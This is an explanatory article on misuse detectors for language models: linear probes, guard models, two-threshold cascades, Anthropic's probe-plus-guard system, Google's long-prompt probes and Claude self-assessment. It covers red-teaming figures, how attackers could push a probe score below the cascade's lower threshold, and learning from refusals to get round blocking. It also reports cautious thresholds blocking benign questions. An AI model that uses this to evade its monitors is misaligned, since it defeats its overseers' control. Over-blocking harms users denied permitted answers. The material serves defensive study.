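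Published accuracy figures may be for decisions made after the model has begun its answer. For SingProbe's tests on harmful prompts, Ant Group let the model write up to 512 tokens and averaged the probe's scores over the answer. The best version had an average F1 of 0.867, close to the 0.871 of the best separate guard. An operator who wants to block prompts before the answer begins cannot assume the same accuracy.

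A probe that waits for the answer to begin can warn of harmful text before it appears. Ant Group took 500 prompts, each followed by a harmless opening of an answer, recorded the probe's score at the end of each opening, and had the model continue each one eight times. A separate guard classified about 2% of the continuations as unsafe when the score was in the lowest range and 43% when it was in the highest. Stopping every answer that scored in the highest range would cause many false alarms, because more than half of those continuations were safe.

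Some detectors need much more computation than a linear probe:

| Detector | Extra work for each input |
|---|---|
| MTK on Llama-2-7B | Comparing the last token with 1,600 anchors at 32 layers, about 420 million operations |
| GradSafe | A forward pass with the reply "Sure", then a backward pass |
| Feature squeezing | One more run of the classifier for each squeezer |
| Feinman and colleagues' uncertainty measure | 50 runs of the classifier |

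MTK's comparisons add little computation, because it makes them once per prompt and the model needs about 14 billion operations for a single token. GradSafe needs far more because it runs a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Together, the two passes take about 42 billion operations per token on the same model.

Repeated runs matter most to a customer who pays for each one. Feature squeezing with two squeezers triples the bill for a rented image classifier, because the classifier runs on the original image and two squeezed versions. The customer can send all three at the same time, which limits the delay but not the cost.

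### Keeping a probe working when the model changes

A probe's weights fit one version of one model, and operators change their models often. They may quantize a model (store its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory) or fine-tune it for a new task. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested what happens when the operator changes the model but not the probe.

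Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to recognise four things: harmful prompts, personal information, high-stakes situations, and the difference between unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them. The updates included five kinds of quantization and several kinds of LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop and an AUROC below 0.70 as a failure:

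| Update | Tests | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate or merged into the model | 1,440 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 240 | 54% | 14% |

Quantization aims to preserve the model's outputs, and Duan's results suggest that it largely preserves the activations too. Fine-tuning has no such aim.

The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, 57% of the tests for personal information showed a big drop, compared with 36% for harmful prompts and 8% for telling unsafe requests from safe lookalikes. AUROC again understated the loss at a strict threshold. For harmful prompts, the median AUROC fell by 0.024, while the median detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

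The models had not lost the information the probes needed. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of the model.
2. Fit a map A that turns the new activations into approximations of the old ones.
3. Apply the old probe to A·φ(x), where φ(x) stands for the new model's activations.

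This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Duan used a lenient criterion, counting a case as repaired if the probe regained half the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. The probes for harmful prompts did much better, recovering to an AUROC between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update. The operator needs to have kept the old model, or its activations for the chosen prompts.

Duan's models are small, and the updates left their architecture unchanged. A new generation of a model may have a different number of layers and activations, in which case the old probe cannot take its activations as input. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this problem by describing each input through its relation to a fixed set of anchor prompts, as MTK does. They join the activations of all layers into one vector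 and calculate the angle between that vector and each anchor's (the arccosine of their cosine similarity).

With 600 anchors, a model of any size produces 600 numbers per input. The operator can therefore train a probe on one model, run the anchors through a second model without labelling anything, and use the same probe on that model.

Bakker and Louizos tested how well probes transfer between models, using six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The probes predicted whether Llama Guard 3 would label an exchange unsafe. On exchanges based on prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, average AUROC was 0.949 on the model the probe was trained on and 0.864 on a different model. On ToxicChat prompts, it fell from 0.875 to 0.836. The probes had not been trained on labels from the new model, but the losses are large enough to justify retraining when labels are available. Transfer sometimes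 failed even though a probe trained on the new model could detect the same property.

Portable probes could let a vendor develop one detector for many open-weight models. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes another possible approach, GAVEL, which recognises elements such as "create content" and "personal information" in a model's activations and combines them into rules for detecting activity such as phishing. Its designers want users to share these rules, as security teams already do with malware detection rules. GAVEL is still a research project. Like the probes, it needs access to activations, so it would not help a customer of a closed API.

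### New users, new attacks and the guard's upkeep

A guard model that reads only text can stay in place when the protected model changes, as long as it still understands what the new model does. The table sets out the work after each kind of change:

| Change | Probe | Detector that compares the model's outputs | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower numerical precision | Spot checks | Check the threshold | None |
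| Fine-tuning | Test, then realign or retrain; reset the threshold | Reset the threshold | None, unless the rules change |
| Replacement by a new model | Train a new probe or transfer the old one; reset the threshold | Reset the threshold | Check that it understands what the new model does |
| Different users or uses | Add examples; reset the threshold | Reset the threshold | Add examples; reset the threshold |
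| New attack | Retrain for each model | Test; it may need a new comparison | Retrain once for all models |

Probes, like guards, can be expensive to adapt to new uses. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on very long ones. Training directly on long prompts gave results similar to those of their improved designs, but cost more than ten times as much because the software has to move so many activations through memory.

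An operator needs the activations to retrain a probe against a new attack. Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute them during training than to store and reload them, and they could train several versions of a probe on the same activations at once. Retraining a guard takes more resources, but a vendor can then send the same update to every customer, whereas updating SingProbe would require retraining 29 probes.

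### Audits and privacy

Anyone can download a public guard model and measure how often it flags harmless prompts in a particular language. Outsiders can test the SingProbe probes the same way if they have the hardware to run the protected models.

Private detectors are harder to examine. Cunningham and colleagues gave outside testers API access to the model defended by Anthropic's system, and government institutes in Britain and the United States also tested versions of it. Testers can see whether an attack gets through, but they can't tell from a refusal alone whether the probe, a separate classifier or the model's own training stopped it. To measure the probe's error rates, an auditor needs the developer to provide either the probe's scores or the probe itself and the activations.

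Testing the detector alone is not enough. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole system. Schmitt-Ulms warns that activations from vLLM can differ slightly from those of the software researchers often use to collect them. A probe that an auditor approved in one program may therefore behave differently in the other.

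An outside filter reduces privacy because its vendor receives every prompt it screens. An application on a closed API already sends its users' messages to the model's provider, and an outside filter adds a second recipient. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers to keep patients' messages private would lose that protection if it sent them to an outside filter. It could instead run a guard model locally, and one the size of Gemma 3 4B takes 8 gigabytes of memory, or 2.6 at reduced precision.

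A probe inside the protected model can work without sending the prompt to anyone, but its software may leave copies of the prompt behind. By default, vLLM's extraction feature saves files to the server's temporary folder that contain the activations and the prompt's tokens. Anyone with access to these files can reconstruct the text from the tokens. For online use, vLLM's documentation recommends keeping the files in memory instead of on disk and deleting them soon after use.

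## Systems that combine internal and external detectors

A developer that serves its own model can run both a probe on the model's activations and a guard model on the text. Anthropic and Google each published a study of such a combination in January 2026. The combination is worth having only if the two detectors make different mistakes, because a guard that misses exactly the attacks the probe misses adds expense without catching any more attacks.

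### Why different mistakes help

Suppose two detectors give benign inputs scores that average 0 and attacks scores that average 3, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. At a false-positive rate of 1%, each detector alone catches 75% of attacks. If the operator averages the two scores, attacks still score 3 more than benign inputs on average, but the standard deviation shrinks to

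√((1 + ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' random errors. The gain depends entirely on ρ:

| Correlation of errors | Standard deviation of the average | Attacks caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 94% |
| 0 | 0.71 | 97% |

Two guard models trained on the same data and given the same text will probably misclassify many of the same prompts. A probe uses the protected model's internal activations as it processes the prompt, so there is reason to expect its errors to be less correlated with a guard model's.

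An operator can also combine decisions instead of scores and block a prompt on any single alarm, at the price of more false alarms. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) measures this trade-off for guards that screen the input, all of them external:

| Input guards | Cut in attack success | Change in the model's usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| WildGuard, an open guard with 7 billion parameters | 79.9% | −9.6% |
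| Both | 86.7% | −9.6% |
| Both, plus a guard with 20 billion parameters | 94.2% | −9.9% |
| All three, plus a perplexity filter | 95.4% | −11.5% |

If Prompt Guard and WildGuard missed attacks independently, the pair would have cut attack success by about 91%. The actual reduction was smaller, which suggests that they miss some of the same attacks. The perplexity filter reduces usefulness here more than it improves security.

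### The two-threshold cascade

Running every detector on every input is expensive. A cascade runs the cheap detector on everything and the costly one only where the cheap one is unsure. Kramár and colleagues write it with two thresholds. If p is the probe's score for a prompt, then

- the prompt passes if p ≤ τ₁,
- a language model decides if τ₁ < p < τ₂,
- the system flags the prompt if p ≥ τ₂.

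In a hypothetical example, the probe scores 1,000 attacks and 100,000 benign prompts. It puts 20 of the attacks below the lower threshold, 480 between the two thresholds and 500 above the upper one. For the benign prompts, the counts are 94,900, 5,090 and 10. The guard flags 90% of the attacks it receives and 1% of the benign prompts it receives.

| | Attacks caught | Benign prompts flagged | Prompts the guard reads |
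|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 900 | 1,000 | 101,000 |
| Cascade | 932 | 61 | 5,570 |

The cascade is better on all three measures, but the example assumes that the guard performs as well on prompts with uncertain probe scores as on the rest. Prompts that are hard for the probe to classify may well be harder for the guard too.

The 20 attacks that score below the lower threshold, τ₁, get through without reaching the guard, so the cascade can catch at most 98% of attacks, however good the guard is. An attacker who can push the probe's score below τ₁ can therefore bypass the guard. The operator can raise the 98% limit by lowering τ₁, but the guard then runs more often. This is acceptable because an alarm from the probe only uses some computation, whereas an alarm from a stand-alone detector denies a user an answer.

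Kramár and colleagues also work out how to choose the thresholds. They start by sending every prompt to the language model and then hand prompts over to the probe from both ends of its scale, passing the lowest-scoring ones and flagging the highest-scoring ones. If the probe passes the k lowest-scoring prompts, the error changes by

L(k) = Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ (ℓᵢ⁻ − ℓᵢᴸᴹ),

where ℓᵢ⁻ is the loss from passing prompt i and ℓᵢᴸᴹ is the loss from the language model's verdict on it. A similar sum covers the top of the scale. What happens at one end does not affect the other, so the procedure can keep taking whichever saving adds the least error. (It first smooths out bumps in the two curves, by letting the operator apply one pair of thresholds to a random share of traffic and another pair to the rest.)

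The terms of this sum can be negative. When the probe passes a harmless prompt that the language model would wrongly flag, using the probe's result saves a call to the language model and avoids a mistake. A cascade can therefore have a lower error than the language model alone.

Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 object detector by Viola and Jones, in which a fast stage rejected most of an image. Neither stage has to be a probe. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system in which a fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology, and a classifier that needs more compute runs only if it is. *D²-Monitor* (2026) describes a cascade for diffusion language models in which both stages are probes. A linear probe scores every step of the revision, and the monitor counts the steps with scores close to the boundary. If there are enough of them, a larger probe examines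 the activations from those steps. This takes little compute, but both probes read the same activations, so they may share more mistakes than a probe and a guard would.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's original constitutional classifiers read the prompt and the answer separately. Further testing exposed weaknesses in this separation, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, a guard model that reads the prompt together with the answer as it is generated. This made the system more robust but increased the computation it needed by half.

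They then tried a cascade of two guards. A guard about a third the size of the main one screened everything and passed on about 10% of traffic. The small guard's share of the cost was

(1/3) / (1/3 + 0.1) ≈ 77%,

so escalating less would hardly have saved anything. A cheaper first stage would, and a linear probe adds almost no computation.

The probe has to output a prediction after every token, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges can open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one may turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways.

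They first average the probe's raw scores (its logits) over the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (1/16) Σₖ₌₀¹⁵ zₜ₋ₖ.

If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it each score −2, the average is about −1.4, which still counts as harmless. The probe raises an alarm only when several tokens in a row look suspicious. In live use, it instead uses a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight, because this requires storing only one number.

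They also weight each token's contribution to the training loss by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ).

Suppose the smoothed scores at three points in a harmful exchange are −4, −3 and 2. The weights are then 0.2%, 0.7% and 99.1%, so training barely penalizes the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange with the same scores, the third score is a confident false alarm, and training corrects it strongly because it has 99.1% of the weight. This weighting suits a system in which one alarm stops the whole answer.

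Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming (organised attempts to break the defence), using only participants whose exchanges were not in the training data. They set every detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against a probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. This probe beat the smaller guard and nearly matched the larger one, which they had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers or were trained without the smoothing or the weighting did worse. However, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the guards did.

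Averaging the probe's score with the larger guard's worked better than either detector alone, and clearly better than averaging the two guards' scores. To find out why, Cunningham and colleagues compared how the detectors ranked the same jailbreak attempts by how suspicious they seemed. The probe's ranking agreed less with the larger guard's than the two guards' rankings agreed with each other. The probe was trained on the same kind of data as the guards, with labels from a guard model, so the difference must come largely from the probe's input. The researchers chose the weights for each average on the same attacks they used to test it, which somewhat inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger guard.

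The production version, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, works as follows:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes its answer.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a guard based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange.
3. The system computes 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_guard and refuses if the result is too high.

With a probe score of 2 and a guard score of −3, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. If the refusal threshold were 0, the guard's score would outweigh the probe's and the answer would continue. Unlike in the two-threshold cascade, the probe alone cannot cause a refusal, and its score still counts after the guard produces one.

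From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in shadow mode, scoring exchanges without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the guard, and the system would have refused 0.05%.

The new cascade used about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A newer guard model and faster software account for roughly a threefold reduction, so the cascade and the probe account for a factor of about 14. The new cascade also used about eight times less compute than the cascade of two guards. If the larger guard's compute is 1 unit, the cascade of two guards used 1/3 + 0.1 ≈ 0.43 units, and the new one uses only the 0.055 units for escalated traffic.

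### Red-teaming results for the four systems

Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to attack each system, with a maximum reward of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each of those answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Protected model | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
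|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two guards | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and guard | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The system with the probe had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to develop. None of them got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The system refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it, but less than the oldest one.

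One vulnerability is little evidence for ranking the systems. If the newest system were exactly as vulnerable as the oldest, and every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The comparison with the exchange classifier is weaker still, because at that system's rate the same number of attempts would produce one or none almost half the time. The data are consistent with the probe having cut costs without loss of robustness, but they do not establish that it made the system more robust.

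For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and gave the attackers sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have made attacks easier to develop. But the protected model also changed from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, and a newer model may refuse more by itself. The researchers doubt that this switch mattered much, because in Anthropic's earlier work the classifiers had mostly determined how robust the whole system was.

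No participant in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two guards either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Finding no universal jailbreak in such a programme therefore does not rule one out. Anthropic reported that nobody had yet discovered one for the system with the probe. The rates in the table come from Anthropic's own programme, not from the outside institutes that also tested the system.

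### Google's probes and million-token prompts

Kramár and colleagues studied a narrower task than Anthropic's, recognising requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes use only the prompt's activations from one layer in the middle of the model. The main difficulty was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, but to reduce training costs the researchers trained most of their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short prompts.

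The simplest probe scores every token and takes the mean, which fails when only a few tokens matter. If 20 tokens in a million score 8 and the rest score −1, the mean is −0.9998, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. This probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts.

An attention probe learns to give important tokens more weight, but the small weights on a million ordinary tokens still add up, and it missed 88% of the long attacks. Using the highest-scoring token instead of an average avoids this problem, but it can flag a long harmless prompt if just one of its tokens happens to score high. One probe built this way missed only 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts.

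The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is a compromise. It takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens,

v̄ₜ = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ, with j running over the ten tokens that end at t,

where vⱼ is a token's score and αⱼ its learned weight, and uses the highest average anywhere in the prompt. A short harmful passage can raise this maximum however long the rest is, whereas a single odd token usually cannot. The table compares it with other probes and with language models that Kramár and colleagues instructed to classify the same prompts:

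| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Automated red-teaming missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
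| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

Training the attention probe directly on long prompts gave the best overall result of any probe, at 22 times the training cost.

The selected probe was weakest against automated red-teaming, missing 42% of the harmful requests that another model had rewritten. The attacking model had one try per request and no feedback from the detector, so a persistent attacker could probably do better. An automated search through about 2,500 probe designs with Google's AlphaEvolve system led to a probe that missed 28%, but its overall error was only slightly lower than the selected probe's.

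In their table, Kramár and colleagues report lower overall errors for Flash and Pro than for any of their probes. This contradicts their statement that one probe, a variant of the selected one, outperforms all the language models. That probe has an overall error of 2.50%. The probes do beat Flash Lite, the smallest of the three models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' cost.

The overall error is a weighted average. Kramár and colleagues state weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions, but the individual error rates in the table reproduce its overall figures only if missed attacks also have a weight of 2. Flash's lead over the probes is the safer finding because it would hold under the stated weights too, with an error of about 3.1%. Pro's error would rise to about 4.1%, and two probes that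 now trail it would do better.

Flash and the selected probe also failed on different prompts. The probe missed 2.4% of prompts made with published jailbreaks, and Flash missed 8.7%. On attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, the probe missed 26.3% and Flash missed 13.5%. These differences suit a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and defers the rest to Flash. When the probe deferred about 8% of prompts, the error fell below what either achieved alone. Another setting beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of its cost. Deferring more prompts than in the best setting made the results worse.

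The results are very uncertain, though, because most of the settings have overlapping error bars. The researchers also drew the cost curve from the test data, so an operator who had to fix the thresholds in advance might gain less. The cascade helps with the rewritten requests only where the probe's score is uncertain, because requests that the probe passes with high confidence never reach Flash.

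### A model that assesses its own conversations

In October 2026 Anthropic described a detector that is hard to classify as internal or external. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives its reason in one sentence.

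In self-assessment, the protected model classifies the whole conversation after it has answered. This differs from an input filter in timing and scope, and from a probe because the model itself does the classifying, using all its layers, and gives its verdict as text.

Like a probe, this method adds little computation. A separate guard would have to process the conversation from the beginning, but the protected model has already done so, and its intermediate results are still in memory. It only has to process the short instruction and generate a few tokens of output. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, puts the extra computation at less than 2%.

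At a 1% false-positive rate on Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier was also a language model following instructions, so the 78% measures agreement between two models and leaves out any harmful conversation that both missed. Anthropic has used the method since June 2026, and Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that it uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

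Anthropic uses the assessments to find accounts for review rather than to block real traffic, for which a false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high. According to 凤凰网, the company groups the flags by customer every night and passes accounts with several serious ones to its safety team. Grouping makes a customer who triggers dozens of flags stand out and gives little weight to one odd conversation. In one case, this led to a customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the responsible American centre.

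Self-assessment reduced attackers' success only from 79% to 54% when used as a real-time block, because attackers could learn from each refusal, according to 凤凰网 (ifeng.com). Anthropic therefore runs it silently, after the model has answered.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, raises the objection that a prompt that persuades the model to cooperate may also persuade it to give a favourable assessment, since the same weights produce both the response and the assessment. A small guard model understands less, but the prompt was not written to persuade it. Self-assessment could therefore be the detector whose errors have the highest correlation ρ with the protected model's own.

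The evidence so far partly contradicts O'Shei's worry. Detection improved sharply with model size, from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. Detection of fraud or cyberattacks also barely dropped when Anthropic left all examples of that category out of the training. Larger models evidently apply a general understanding of harm when they look back at a conversation. But these tests measure how well the models recognise misuse in general, while O'Shei's worry is about conversations in which a jailbreak has just worked. O'Shei expects operators to keep both kinds of check, and the poor result in real-time blocking is a good reason to do so.

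### Safety margins, fallbacks and a switch

A combined system still needs a threshold, and Anthropic has since chosen a more cautious one. For Claude Fable 5, it widened what it calls the safety margin, the range of benign and low-risk requests close to forbidden ones that its classifiers also block. Anthropic accepts more false alarms in return for fewer misses. It uses the classifiers alongside access controls, safety training and monitoring after the fact.

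Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" was enough to make the service switch to a weaker model, though the same question later got a normal answer. A cautious threshold is easier to tolerate when the service switches models instead of refusing, because the user still gets a reply. This works only if users know about the switch. Anthropic at first lowered the quality of answers to requests about training advanced language models without telling anyone. After an angry reaction, it began to switch users openly to Claude Opus 4.8 for these requests. However, attackers can use an open switch as feedback, which they would not get from silent monitoring.

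Calculations that treat detectors' errors as independent also assume that every detector is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that no choice of detectors would have prevented. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) traces it to a setting meant for internal tests. The setting turned off blocking and, unexpectedly, the classifiers' logging, so the system, which about 50,000 people used, neither stopped suspicious conversations nor marked them for review.

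Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the stored conversations. Staff read the 62 that had high-risk flags and did not come from red-teaming, and found none that had given an attacker usable help. The harm was therefore small, as far as anyone can tell. However, the company had not counted the contractors' system as something to assess in its February 2026 risk report, and the gap stayed open after that report. If the same switch had controlled both a probe and a guard, both would have stopped working.
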